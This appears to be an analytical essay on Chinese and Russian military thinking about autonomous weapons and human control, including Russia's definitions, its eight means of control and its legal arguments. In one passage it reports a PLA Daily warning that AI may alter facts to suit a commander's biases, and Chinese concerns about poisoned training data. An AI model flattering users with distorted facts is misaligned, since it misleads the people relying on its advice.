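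Some writers would let humans move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". According to Lim, *PLA Daily* articles on autonomy typically envision commanders delegating "bounded autonomy" while keeping the authority to intervene. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), which draws on PLA newspapers, similarly says that soldiers decide when to enter and leave the chain of operations. It says the biggest technical challenge is ensuring that they can take over at any time. This is close to China's later diplomatic position that an autonomous weapon is acceptable only if people can suspend it.

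The same paper predicts "flash wars" and says that once hypersonic weapons and swarms arrive, "the autonomous fighting between intelligent systems might be the only way out". If the fighting is too fast for soldiers, they can't take over whenever they choose, and the paper doesn't resolve this contradiction.

Chinese writers who predict that humans will leave the loop do not always recommend it. An article in the PLA Daily (2020) raised the possibility that human supervision might weaken greatly or disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions, but listed this among the dangers of military AI. An AI system might pick out targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as war began, leaving the other side so little time to respond that both would be tempted to strike first. The article compared competition in military AI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which no great power dares to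 fall behind even though the systems are unreliable.

The case for removing humans is strongest in missile defence. A missile that appears 30 kilometres from a ship and flies at one kilometre per second arrives in 30 seconds, and several navies already have automatic modes for defending against such attacks. The case is much weaker for a munition searching a road for guns, where taking ten seconds for a human to look at the image would rarely matter, provided the radio link works.

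Kania expected in 2020 that the PLA would keep humans in or on the loop in the near term, mainly for technical reasons. Kania found no clear evidence that the PLA was more eager than other militaries to remove them, but warned that this could change if a human in the loop became a liability. Discussion of "meaningful human control" was less established in Chinese writing than in American writing, and legal and ethical concerns were less prominent. The PLA also had no career track equivalent to that of American military lawyers.

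### The Party and its officers

The PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party. Kania thought Party leaders would hesitate to give freedom of action to individual humans, "let alone machines", for fear of losing the Party's "absolute command". Kania considered it all but certain that one human, Xi Jinping, would stay in the loop for nuclear weapons.

But the Party also distrusts its own officers, which gives it a reason to rely more on software. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. They conclude that the PLA wants software to support commanders' decisions partly to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so few of its officers have commanded in combat.

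Purges have made the shortage worse. By August 2026, Lim writes, only Xi and a career disciplinary official remained of the Central Military Commission's seven members, and the post of chief of joint staff was empty. Lim argues that the purges and the investment in AI both come from distrust of human commanders. *PLA Daily* writers give almost no support to the idea that software could replace those commanders. They defend the commander's role in operational terms more than twenty times as often as in terms of Party control. Lim rightly warns against reading too much into that ratio, because operational arguments can serve political purposes.

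Party control also differs from human control of weapons. Suppose a lieutenant can see a school bus beside a gun, but a distant headquarters has assigned a munition to strike the gun and the software has approved the attack. If the lieutenant has no authority to stop the attack, the Party still has command, but the person who knows most about the target has no control over the weapon. Software that compensates for weak junior officers could make this arrangement more common.

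Some PLA writers do not want to reduce officers' discretion. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* describes PLA writing since the purges in which front-line commanders make their own plans for achieving their superiors' objectives.

An October 2026 *PLA Daily* article on "flexible command" also recommends delegating authority as the situation changes, but only if command remains centralized and unified.

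### What larger samples show

Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for Chinese terms about AI, command and Party control. In 2018, 45 articles stated that a human commander makes the final decision when an operation uses AI, compared with 153 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share stating this principle grew only from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Most of the increase reflects more writing about AI, but the newspaper's writers kept stating the principle as their enthusiasm for AI grew. Because Lim counted key phrases, the totals might include some articles that only describe foreign debates.

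Bresnick used a smaller sample and read it more closely: 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, including 59 about obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59 and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Many of these authors hoped AI would help China overtake the United States, but they had serious doubts about the technology:

- AI could not make value judgments or tell combatants from non-combatants.
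- Its reasoning was hard to explain, so commanders might not trust its advice, or might rely on it too much.
- An enemy could poison its training data or fool its image recognition.
- China had little combat data to train it on, and exercises were a poor substitute. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy added that some military data was still on paper.
- Sensors struggled to separate military from civilian ships in crowded waters.

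Some of these authors also worried that communications would fail in an intense war, when operators would lose the ability to suspend their weapons.

The sample ends in December 2022, before large language models spread through military research, and AI has improved a great deal since. But PLA writers still express doubts. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that a June 2026 *PLA Daily* article warned that AI might alter facts to suit its user's biases. A commander's approval is a poor safeguard if the software has learned to recommend what that commander already wants. In November, another *PLA Daily* article argued that AI had hidden uncertainty in every link of the command chain rather than removing it.

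These doubts have not led the newspaper to oppose military AI. After the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a *PLA Daily* commentary urged the PLA to integrate AI faster, as Liu reported in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*. Many of these writers treat unreliability as a problem for engineers and trainers to solve so that the PLA can use the weapons.

Lim found about 340 articles that connect AI with data quality, and others about false reporting, but none that discusses the risk that officers frightened by purges might send up false reports that then mislead the AI. That risk would matter most for software that uses readiness or logistics reports, and much less for a munition that recognizes tanks with its own camera.

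### Weapons on show and in service

Kania points out that nobody can judge a weapon's autonomy from its appearance. The same drone might fly under remote control or by itself, depending on its software.

The air force operates the GJ-1 and GJ-2 drones for reconnaissance and precision strikes. The GJ-1's designer called it "highly intelligent" and said it could land by itself in unexpected conditions. But landing is not one of the critical functions, and as far as is publicly known, remote operators choose the drones' targets. Kania describes such drones as having limited autonomy that the PLA could upgrade.

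Exhibitors at the Zhuhai air show have presented more ambitious systems. Huanqiu, a Chinese state-owned news site, describes swarms that choose their own routes and organize themselves according to the task, a large drone named Jiutian that can release such swarms, and four-legged "robot wolves" that work in packs alongside infantry. These descriptions concern movement and teamwork, and a swarm that plans its own route may still need a human to approve each strike. At a parade in September 2025, the PLA also showed autonomous combat aircraft designed to accompany piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The display does not establish what the aircraft's software can do or who authorizes them to fire.

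The degree of human control may also depend on the commander's choice. A senior designer at a state missile company, quoted by Kania, expected future cruise missiles to let commanders control them in real time, add tasks in flight or simply fire and forget. The same missile could then be used with or without a human in the loop.

Some new systems influence which targets weapons hit without being weapons themselves. An "intelligent strike planning system" that China unveiled in 2026 helps commanders and pilots rank targets, according to Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026). Humans still launch the attack, but if they accept the ranking without checking it, the software has in practice selected the targets.

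Manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate, so their advertisements are weak evidence of what their drones do, though good evidence of what they think customers want. In 2019 the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese firms were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including for targeted strikes. Kania thought Esper probably meant a product of the company Ziyan. She also warns that Chinese state media may publish some claims to mislead foreign readers.

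A writer in the PLA Daily (2023) gave a less flattering account, which deserves more trust. Discussing teams of crewed and unmanned vehicles, the writer said the unmanned vehicles had little intelligence or autonomy, and wanted them to carry out orders from crewed vehicles with less constant supervision. The PLA may have solved part of this problem since then, but Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far current Chinese forces have adopted AI.

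### From articles to policy

A position that the *PLA Daily* has published for eight years is reasonable evidence of what the PLA is willing to be associated with. Lim calls this "institutional commitment" and distinguishes it from sincerity. A single article is much weaker evidence, even if its author is senior. The translator of Rong and Hu's article found no visible follow-up to their warnings about losing control of AGI, and later PLA writing turned to practical matters such as procurement.

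Censorship makes it hard to tell whether officers don't discuss purges and false data because they haven't noticed the problem or because they can't publish on it. Bresnick doesn't claim that the writers covered in the 2024 study influence the PLA, and some of them probably know little about its secret programmes.

None of this shows what rules would govern an actual attack, such as who may launch a munition where the enemy is likely to jam its link. Procurement requests are more informative because they describe what the PLA wants to buy. Probasco and colleagues found a request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. But most of the requests they found were for small, short projects, and none was for a major weapons system. They also left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later research. Any requirement for an abort function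 or for human approval of a strike would probably appear in those requests.

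## Russia's definition of autonomous weapons and its idea of human control

China's narrow definition limits what its proposed ban would cover. Russia opposes any ban, so its definition mainly limits what the Geneva expert group may discuss. But Russia has given more detail than China about how people should control the weapons.

### The wording

Russia proposed its definition in a working paper of 15 March 2019. In the unofficial English translation, it has four parts:

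- "unmanned technical means", which are machines with no crew on board
- "other than ordnance"
- "intended for carrying out combat and support missions"
- "without any involvement of the operator"

In a 2024 submission to the United Nations Secretary-General, the Russian Federation added "fully autonomous" to the beginning of this text and changed little else.

The definition doesn't mention selecting or attacking targets, the two functions most states focus on. Unlike China's 2018 definition, which lists five characteristics, it doesn't require a weapon to learn or to kill indiscriminately. Taken literally, it includes a driverless ammunition truck, because it covers support missions such as carrying ammunition. It is still narrow, because it excludes ordnance and covers only systems that operate without "any involvement" of an operator, and because Russia refuses to discuss whole classes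 of existing weapons.

Russia's Defence Ministry, like China's military, had used a much broader definition than the country's diplomats. The Russian Federation's *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (4 April 2018) gives the ministry's definition of an "autonomous weapons system" as crewless equipment, other than a munition, that works "under remote control by an operator, autonomously or using the combination of these methods". An ordinary remotely piloted drone would meet this definition.

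In the same 2018 paper, Russia argued that existing military systems with a high degree of automation or autonomy should not count as LAWS. It said experience with these systems showed that they were selective enough to comply with humanitarian law and often outperformed a human controller. It also said that no LAWS were in operation yet, so the expert group could discuss only what future ones with "advanced" AI might be like.

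Russia objected to defining LAWS only by the functions of identifying a target and ordering the strike, because "we would have to include the already available highly automated war systems". This is candid but circular, because Russia assumes that existing systems don't belong in the category and then rejects a definition for including them. Russia's point about selectivity is better, although it would have to be shown for each weapon, and even an accurate weapon still selects its targets.

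The phrase "without any involvement of the operator" leaves unclear whether launching the weapon counts as involvement, a problem China's definition shares. If it does count, no weapon fits the definition. Russia came close to saying this in 2018, when it wrote that an autonomous system, however advanced, "cannot perform its functions without a human behind it". Acheson (2023), in *Taking on the War-Builders*, made the same objection to France's definition. Russia's definition makes more sense if "involvement" means taking part in the mission after launch.

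### Whether "ordnance" includes loitering munitions

In English, "ordnance" can mean guns as well as what they fire, but the Russian original uses *boyepripasy*, which means munitions. The same word appears in the usual Russian term for a loitering munition, *barrazhiruyushchiy boyepripas*. On a plain reading, Russia's definition therefore excludes every loitering munition, including one that finds and attacks targets entirely by itself.

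The 2018 paper gives some support to a different reading, that the Defence Ministry's experts may have been thinking only of simpler munitions when they used the words "not a munition". The ministry listed things its definitions did not cover: unguided munitions, munitions that a human operator controls (by laser or wire, for instance), mines and unexploded ordnance. The list does not include munitions that find their own targets, and it would have been unnecessary if "not a munition" already excluded everything with a warhead. But the 2019 definition has no such list, and the plain reading is still more likely.

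Loitering munitions would fall outside Russia's definition even if they didn't count as ordnance, because in 2019 Russia also opposed discussing unmanned aerial vehicles as LAWS, calling them a particular case of highly automated systems. RAS-NSA, a Canadian research network, describes Russia's KUB as both an unmanned aerial vehicle and a loitering munition, so both exclusions apply to it. Russian sources do not indicate that the KUB can select and attack targets on its own. If a later version could, it would still be outside the definition.

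The table applies the 2019 definition, together with Russia's exclusions of 2018 and 2019, to some real and imagined weapons.

| Weapon | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that finds its own targets | Outside | It is a munition, and also a drone |
| Reusable drone that selects targets and fires missiles at them | Outside | It is a drone |
| Sea mine that recognizes ships by their sound | Outside | It is a munition |
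| Missile defence already in service on a crewed ship | Outside | It is an existing, highly automated system |
| Future ground robot that patrols and shoots with no operator | Inside | No exclusion applies |
| Future crewless submarine that hunts ships with torpedoes | Inside | No exclusion applies |

This leaves mostly future land and sea vehicles within Russia's definition. It is strange that the definition excludes a munition that searches a wide area for a class of objects, which Pakistan called the "paradigm case" in August 2026. Russia did not repeat its sentence about drones in its 2024 submission, so a future drone that needs no operator might now count. It did repeat that existing highly automated systems should not form a "special" category needing immediate restrictions or bans.

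### Eight means of control

Suppose a colonel sends a drone carrying four guided missiles across the front line. It has two hours to search a marked rectangle, five kilometres by four, for armoured vehicles. Its software recognizes the vehicles and fires on them without requesting human approval.

Under the 2019 paper this drone would not be a LAWS. Russia's ideas about control apply to it anyway, because in a 2025 submission to the Secretary-General, the Russian Federation extended them to all weapon systems and military equipment with AI. It listed the same eight means of control as in 2024:

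- *Reliability and fault tolerance.* The drone keeps working, or fails harmlessly, when a part breaks. If satellite navigation fails, for example, a second system can stop it from drifting out of the rectangle.
- *Limits on types of targets.* The software may attack tanks and armoured carriers but not lorries.
- *Limits on duration, area and scale.* These are the two hours, the rectangle and the four missiles.
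- *Timely intervention and deactivation.* Somebody can call the drone back or switch off its weapons.
- *Testing in real operating conditions.* Engineers try the drone in smoke, snow and jamming, where its camera and radio may perform much worse than on a clear day at a test range.
- *Admitting only trained people.* The operators have learned the procedures, including what the software tends to get wrong.
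- *Control over production.* The factory makes sure that the drone it delivers matches the one that passed the tests. A cheaper camera could make the test results worthless.
- *Control over dismantling and disposal.* Old drones and their parts don't end up with someone who has no authority to use them.

In *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), Russia wrote that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could make a weapon more predictable and so help it comply with humanitarian law. On time and area, Russia's list is closer to the seven European states' proposal, which required such limits, than to China's 2022 paper on acceptable weapons, which has none.

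But Russia writes that states *can* exercise control by these means, without saying how many a weapon needs or how strict any of them must be. A limit on duration could be two hours or two weeks. A government could inspect its factories carefully, do nothing else on the list, and still claim to be using one of Russia's means of control.

In its 2024 and 2025 submissions, Russia writes, separately from the list, that the control system "should provide for" intervention "by a human operator or the upper-level control system", up to complete deactivation. This is the closest Russia's position comes to a minimum requirement, but it has two weaknesses. The "upper-level control system" could be software rather than officers at a headquarters, and a weapon could have an off switch without anyone monitoring what it does.

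Russia does include "continuous operator monitoring", with emergency termination on the operator's command, in a separate list of measures that "could be effective" in reducing risk. This would keep a human on the loop for the colonel's whole two hours. But it fits badly with Russia's definition of LAWS, because an operator who continuously monitors a weapon is arguably involved in its mission, so the weapon might no longer count as a LAWS. One could answer that monitoring is not involvement until the operator intervenes.

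### Who answers for the mission, and who sets the rules

Russia also says that the official who assigns a weapon its mission and orders its use is responsible for that use, and that each state decides for itself what form human control takes.

The colonel is the responsible official in the imagined mission. Russia expects this official to know how the weapon works, decide whether using it makes sense, and plan how to use it. In 2018 it added that commanders of different ranks should assess the likely danger to civilians when they set a mission, and take all possible steps to prevent losses. Developers and manufacturers also answer for their own decisions. Investigators therefore always have someone to question after a strike, even if nobody approved that strike, and expecting those questions gives an officer a reason to draw a smaller rectangle.

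Russia's rule gives investigators someone to question, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone is at fault. If the drone destroys a combine harvester because of a flaw that no test revealed, the colonel may have had no reason to expect it, and the programmer didn't choose the target. A court might acquit both of them, and it's possible that no human made a blameworthy decision, or even a decision about the harvester.

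The claim about national discretion also dates from 2018. By 2021 Russia had added that "not only direct operation" can ensure effective control over a machine. It rejects the term "meaningful human control", saying that it has no general relation to law and only politicizes the talks. The PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a chapter from a Russian think tank that mostly defends the government's view, expands on this objection. It argues that deciding how "meaningful" control is would be an arbitrary value judgment, which states could use to pursue their own interests.

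In its 2025 submission, Russia also rejected the chair's less ambitious compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgement", which leaves a great deal to circumstances. Russia therefore seems to object to any common standard of control, even a flexible one.

The two claims reinforce each other. The colonel is responsible for using the drone properly, and the colonel's own state decides what proper control involves. Humanitarian law still binds both the colonel and the state, but foreign governments would have no agreed rule on human control by which to judge the colonel's orders.

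### The same mission with approval of each attack

Suppose the drone finds a tank after 50 minutes. Twenty people are queuing for water beside it.

If the army requires a human to approve each attack, a drone that finds a tank has to send a picture to an operator and wait. An operator who sees a queue near the tank can refuse the strike, then approve it once the tank has driven a kilometre down the road. The army loses the target if the tank gets away or the radio link fails.

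Under the colonel's orders, the drone fires as soon as it recognizes the tank. The colonel decided 50 minutes earlier that armour in this rectangle was worth attacking and that few civilians were likely to be near it. A human made a decision in both versions, but the colonel's decision covered a class of vehicles in 20 square kilometres rather than the one tank in one place that the operator decided about.

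In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Mako describes Russia's argument that officers can keep oversight through mission planning and the authority to abort, without being in the loop for every engagement. The colonel could abort the mission if somebody noticed the queue in time, but Russia's list does not require the drone to show anyone a picture before it fires.

Approving each attack gives a person the chance to see the queue, though an operator who approves everything or has only a blurred image may still miss it.

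### The 2022 concept and other domestic documents

Russia's main domestic document on the subject is a "Concept of Activities of the Armed Forces" for developing and using weapon systems with AI, which the Defence Ministry adopted in 2022. Russia presented it to the expert group in spring 2023 in a working paper (listed by UNODA as CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.5). In *Russian military debates AI development and use*, Bendett (2023), an analyst at the American research organization CNA, described what is almost certainly this document as the ministry's one official public text on AI across the military. Bendett wrote that it "enshrines human control over many aspects" of military AI.

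According to the PIR Center, Russia's March 2023 paper bars indiscriminate and disproportionate use of LAWS and requires precautions to protect civilians. It leaves the decision on whether and how to use them to the person who plans the operation and writes the weapon's mission. The PIR Center also cites the 2023 paper for Russia's definition of LAWS, so the definition still excluded munitions after the concept was issued. Mako describes the concept as internal guidelines for human accountability.

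These descriptions are consistent about who decides, but they omit the details that would matter most to the colonel: the rank needed to authorize a mission without approval of each strike, the longest time a weapon may search, and what it must do when it loses contact. The Defence Ministry may have such rules in classified orders. The public record shows a principle of command but not how strictly the armed forces apply it.

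Russia has described its checks on weapons in slightly more detail. According to the 2019 working paper, a state-wide system tests prototypes at every stage of development and continues to check weapons in service. The checks cover performance, environmental effects and compliance with the duty to review new weapons. Mako also cites domestic controls in the form of a national AI strategy to 2030 and criminal penalties for breaches of humanitarian law.

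Russian officials have sometimes sounded stricter at home than their diplomats do in Geneva. In August 2023, TASS reported that Alexander Osadchuk, who headed the Defence Ministry's directorate for innovation, had said that AI would never have the right to use weapons. "We will never be able to trust this to artificial intelligence," he told a television interviewer, though he allowed that AI could identify things and advise on decisions. His statement forbids the colonel's mission if it applies to each shot, but adds nothing to the Geneva papers if it applies only to the order that starts a mission.

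Bendett found a similar range of opinion among Russian military writers. Ministry officials insisted that a human commander always makes the final decision. Others expected that people would eventually mainly monitor the battlefield and the attack commands, and analyse decisions that robots had made. Some experts thought the military intended to hand combat decisions over to machines entirely. In 2020 the deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, roughly Russia's equivalent of the American defence research agency DARPA, predicted that robots would replace human fighters because they act faster, more accurately and more selectively.

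Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said in December 2025 that troops had begun receiving unmanned systems with automatic target acquisition that year, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025). "Acquisition" can mean finding and tracking a target that a human then approves, so we can't tell from the announcement who decides to fire.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

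The Russian Federation's 2025 submission extends the eight means to all military AI. It also adds a sentence saying that a human is always responsible for decisions to use force, and that human control over such a decision rests on all the information available at the time. For the colonel, the time of the decision is most naturally the launch. On that reading, facts that emerge after 50 minutes don't count against the colonel's control, although they might still create a duty to call the drone back.

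In June 2026 Russia sent another paper to the United Nations for consultations on military AI. It says that states determine the specific forms of human control at national level and need not rely exclusively on direct control. The paper repeats the eight means, now calling them "possible methods". It omits the earlier sentence about what a control system "should provide for", so intervention is now one option among several.

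The omission may be only a matter of length, since most of the 2026 paper deals with other subjects and it refers readers to the 2025 submission for Russia's basic approach. But the omitted sentence was the only one about control that sounded like a requirement for the weapon itself. If Russia considered the off switch indispensable, it would probably have kept that sentence.

In the 2026 paper, Russia calls it inappropriate to bring "reliability, explainability and traceability" into the discussion because it considers them subjective and non-legal. Yet two pages later, it lists greater reliability first among the methods of human control. Russia's 2025 submission does the same, and also rejects predictability, which Russia had recommended in 2021 as a benefit of limits on time and area. Russia could consistently argue that engineers should aim for reliability but that the term is unsuitable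 for a treaty. Other states then couldn't hold Russia to the measure it lists first.

### Two hours after launch

Control at the design and planning stage can considerably limit the harm an autonomous weapon does. A working timer can end a drone's search for targets after two hours, and a drone that carries four missiles can make at most four mistaken strikes. If tests show that it confuses snow-covered tractors with tanks, the army can keep it out of farmland in winter. An operator who approves every strike would discover some faults of this kind only after they had killed someone.

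How much testing protects civilians depends on where the colonel sends the drone, and the same tested weapon would be much safer in an empty desert than among civilian traffic. If the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for armour, engineers who run a trial with 50 civilian vehicles have only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing any error. But if 2,000 civilian vehicles pass through the rectangle during the mission, the software will on average mistake two of them for armour. If there are also two real tanks and the software recognizes both, half of the vehicles it treats as targets will be civilian.

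The colonel's information about who is in the rectangle becomes less reliable as time passes. In two hours, a person walking at five kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres, and a car at 60 covers 120, so by the end of the mission the rectangle may contain people who were nowhere near it when the colonel checked. With a limit of ten minutes, the colonel would need to consider only walkers from within about 800 metres and cars from within ten kilometres. A short limit is therefore a real form of control, because a long one leaves the colonel responsible for a place whose population may have changed completely.

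Engineers can prepare for some changes, for example by programming the drone to hold its fire when its camera detects people near a tank. That might have saved the people queuing for water. Other changes don't show up on a camera. A ceasefire may begin after an hour, friendly troops may capture the tank, or its crew may agree by radio to surrender. Whether destroying a tank is worth the risk to a nearby house also depends on the rest of the battle, which can change even if neither the tank nor the house moves.

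Intervention is the only one of Russia's eight means of control that lets a person use new information to change the mission after launch. The others apply before launch, except disposal, which comes long afterwards. Intervention is also the easiest for an enemy to defeat, by jamming the radio. Russia could address this by requiring a drone to stop attacking when it loses contact, or by allowing missions without a link only when they are very short, but its submissions mention neither measure.

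### Russia's reply

Russia's main answer to such examples is that human operators make mistakes too. It wrote in its 2024 submission that LAWS can reduce errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state and guide weapons more accurately towards military targets. This is plausible for some tasks. A frightened soldier with three seconds to identify a vehicle may well do worse than good software, and a machine doesn't fire out of panic or revenge.

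Russia calls this advantage "common knowledge" and cites no figures. It had said in 2018 that no LAWS existed, so the experience behind the claim must come from the automated systems it wants to keep out of that category. It also counts an operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the sources of error. Using a machine without such attitudes removes the risk that they will lead a soldier to shoot at the wrong people, but also the chance that they will lead a soldier to refuse an unlawful order or spare someone who is trying to surrender.

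Russia also replied in 2018 that critics "forget" that the machine's functions come from humans, who set the rules for identifying and attacking targets through algorithms. People did write the software for the colonel's drone and choose its targets, but critics object that those people did not know about the queue for water.

A comparison with artillery provides a better defence, although Russia doesn't spell it out. A gunner can't call back a shell in flight, yet we still consider artillery to be under human control. We judge the gunner by what was known at the time of firing, and Russia's 2025 sentence about available information suggests the same standard. But a shell is typically in the air for no more than a minute or two and goes to a place that a human chose, while the drone searches for two hours and selects the place itself. The comparison works for short missions confined to a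 small area, so it would justify the colonel only if the limits on time and area were much tighter.

Requiring a human to control every strike would not guarantee lawful conduct either. Mako points out that Russian operators in Ukraine have deliberately attacked civilians with drones under their direct, real-time control. Mako treats this as evidence against trusting Russia's safeguards. It also shows that an operator with a perfect communications link can do worse than an autonomous weapon restricted to armoured vehicles, because controlling a weapon doesn't make the operator want to obey the law.

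Russia is more convincing when it says that "meaningful" is hard to measure. Its June 2026 paper made the same complaint about "responsible" use of military AI, asking who would decide whether a state's use was responsible, and by what criteria. The complaint is much weaker when applied to limits on hours, square kilometres and numbers of strikes, which are easy to count and are all on Russia's own list of controls. States could agree on maximum values for them without defining "meaningful". Verifying the limits would be difficult, since they would be set in software and mission orders. But Russia's stated objection is that each state should choose its own forms of control, and that objection would apply to a ten-minute limit as much as to a vague adjective.

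## Russia's argument that existing law is enough

Russia opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons because it thinks existing law is enough. In September 2021 it called existing regulation "sufficient", on the ground that humanitarian law restricts all weapons without exception. But a law can apply to something without being enough to control it. For example, every driver has a duty to drive carefully, and most countries also set speed limits. Völkerrechtsblog's *What Have the Recent UN Attempts to Regulate Lethal Autonomous Weapons Brought?* (2022) makes much the same distinction, saying that international law applies to these weapons but no specific rule covers their autonomy.

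Hardly any government denies that humanitarian law applies, so the real dispute is about whether it suffices. Russia's case has six premises:

1. Humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and needs no adaptation. Russia (2024) repeated this in a paper for that year's meeting of CCW parties.
2. Weapon reviews filter out unlawful systems. In 2021 Russia said it had a "nationwide system" for monitoring compliance with the duty to review.
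3. Humans remain answerable. In its 2024 submission to the United Nations Secretary-General, the Russian Federation wrote that states and individuals, including manufacturers, bear responsibility under international law.
4. Autonomous weapons can be more accurate than human operators. Russia (2024) said so when explaining a vote at the United Nations.
5. The principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience cannot justify a ban by themselves. Russia wrote this in 2021 and again in 2024.
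6. Without agreed terms, it is too early to discuss prohibitions. The Russian Federation put this most plainly in its June 2026 paper on military AI.

### Rules that presuppose human judgement

Distinction, proportionality and precautions all require somebody to judge a particular situation. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that humans must make these judgements, and that autonomous weapons make them harder because the user doesn't know what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but it looks the same to a sensor after it returns to civilian use.

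Russia replies in its June 2026 paper that the law's requirements "apply to humans rather than to machines". On this view, the commander, not the weapon, makes the judgements the law requires, and does so before launch. The Red Cross agrees that a human always decides to launch the attack, but concludes that the user must establish in advance that *every* strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period of the mission, would be lawful. It thinks this is possible only under strict limits, and that weapons that keep learning after activation are probably already unlawful.

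Russia has not accepted these conclusions, although it says existing law applies in full to autonomous weapons. Both sides can therefore agree that the law applies in full and still disagree about which weapons an army may launch.

They also have not agreed on what counts as one attack, which matters for proportionality. If the whole mission of the colonel's four-missile drone is a single attack, the colonel might offset a likely bad strike, on an abandoned vehicle beside a house, against three valuable strikes on tanks. If each strike is a separate attack, each must be proportionate on its own. The ICRC takes the second view, with some allowance for strikes that serve a common purpose, such as disabling one air-defence system, but acknowledges that opinions differ. Russia's papers of 2021, 2024 and 2026 do not address the matter.

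Russia also conceded in its June 2026 paper that a "unified and clear understanding" of how existing law works in practice for military AI is a "necessary precondition" for states to fulfil their obligations. This is hard to reconcile with calling existing law "sufficient", since the law would then need at least that understanding added to it. Russia would supply the understanding through discussion and recommendations, which leave each state free to keep its own interpretation.

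### What Russia accepts for landmines

Russia already belongs to the CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines, which adds rules for one kind of weapon to general humanitarian law. Additional Protocol I had prohibited indiscriminate attacks long before. The mines protocol also requires armies to fence and monitor some minefields and limits how long certain mines may remain active. In its 2024 paper for the CCW parties, Russia called this protocol an "effective mechanism" against the improper use of landmines.

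The Red Cross regards mines that explode on contact as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because nobody chooses the person or vehicle that sets them off. Russia, then, thinks specific rules do some good for these weapons even though the general law applies.

Russia could answer that mines had already harmed many people by 1996, while fully autonomous weapons, in its long-held view, do not yet exist. The PIR Center proposes a stricter test: states should restrict a weapon only on clear evidence that no use of it could comply with the basic principles of humanitarian law. That test would rule out restrictions on mines too. Russia calls mines a legitimate means of defence, yet it accepts rules on how armies use them.

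### Reviews that outsiders cannot see

Russia publishes very little about its weapon reviews. In 2021 it wrote that it fully complies with Article 36 and that its nationwide system is based on existing laws and regulations. In its 2021, 2024 and 2026 papers, Russia does not name the officials who carry out the reviews, explain what a weapon must do to pass, or mention any weapon that failed.

Article 36 doesn't oblige Russia to disclose the methods or results of its weapons reviews, as Russia pointed out in 2024. In June 2026 Russia presented the lack of a disclosure requirement as an advantage, saying it allows a "flexible and effective approach". Without the methods or results, outsiders can't tell whether the approach is effective.

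Even the PIR Center concedes that reviews have no international oversight or established standards, and that the vast majority of states do not conduct them. That is a serious problem for the second premise, which has to hold for every state that buys autonomous weapons. Russia's remedy is for more states to join Additional Protocol I and for existing parties to withdraw their reservations. This would give more states a duty to review weapons, but many states that already have the duty ignore it. The United States, India and Israel, which share much of Russia's argument, have never joined the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons under national policy.

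Reviews are also harder when a weapon's software changes. The Red Cross says a state must review a weapon again if learning alters how it selects or strikes targets. In wartime an army may update a drone every few weeks, and a thorough review of each version would be slow. The Red Cross considers reviews essential but "not a sufficient response on their own".

Russia rejects a compulsory international procedure but would accept a voluntary exchange of good practice that respects national security and trade secrets. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's draft of the elements under discussion, comes close to this position. Under the draft, states "should" conduct reviews and are encouraged to exchange information voluntarily, subject to security and commercial secrecy. Russia could start such an exchange without a treaty.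 In 2024, Australia submitted a paper on its own expert meetings about reviewing autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024).

### Crimes without a guilty mind

An official who orders a mission is generally guilty of a war crime only if they acted with intent, or at least knowledge or recklessness, so an unforeseeable mistake may leave nobody guilty. The PIR Center reports that Human Rights Watch considers the legal and practical obstacles to accountability in such cases insurmountable.

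Command responsibility does not easily fill the gap. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, which Mako lists among the rules Russia relies on, require superiors to prevent and punish breaches by their subordinates. A drone can't commit a crime, so its commander has no subordinate's crime to prevent.

Russia's best reply would be that the gap is narrow and not new. A shell with a faulty fuse can already kill civilians without anyone committing a crime. A mistake can also be foreseeable even if nobody knew when it would happen. An officer who has read that the software confuses tractors with tanks, and launches the weapon over farmland anyway, may well be reckless. But this reply depends on honest testing and on officers seeing the results.

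States can also be liable when no individual is guilty, but usually only if they have broken a rule, and a state may not have broken one if its weapon malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay for harm in such cases, treating it as a "war tort". This would be a good way to compensate victims, but it would require new law, which Russia says is unnecessary.

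Legal responsibility also depends on enforcement, and Russian officers remain answerable in law mainly to Russia itself. Russia withdrew its signature from the treaty of the International Criminal Court in 2016. In 2019 it stopped recognizing the competence of the fact-finding commission that Additional Protocol I created to investigate serious violations.

### Accuracy and the case for rules

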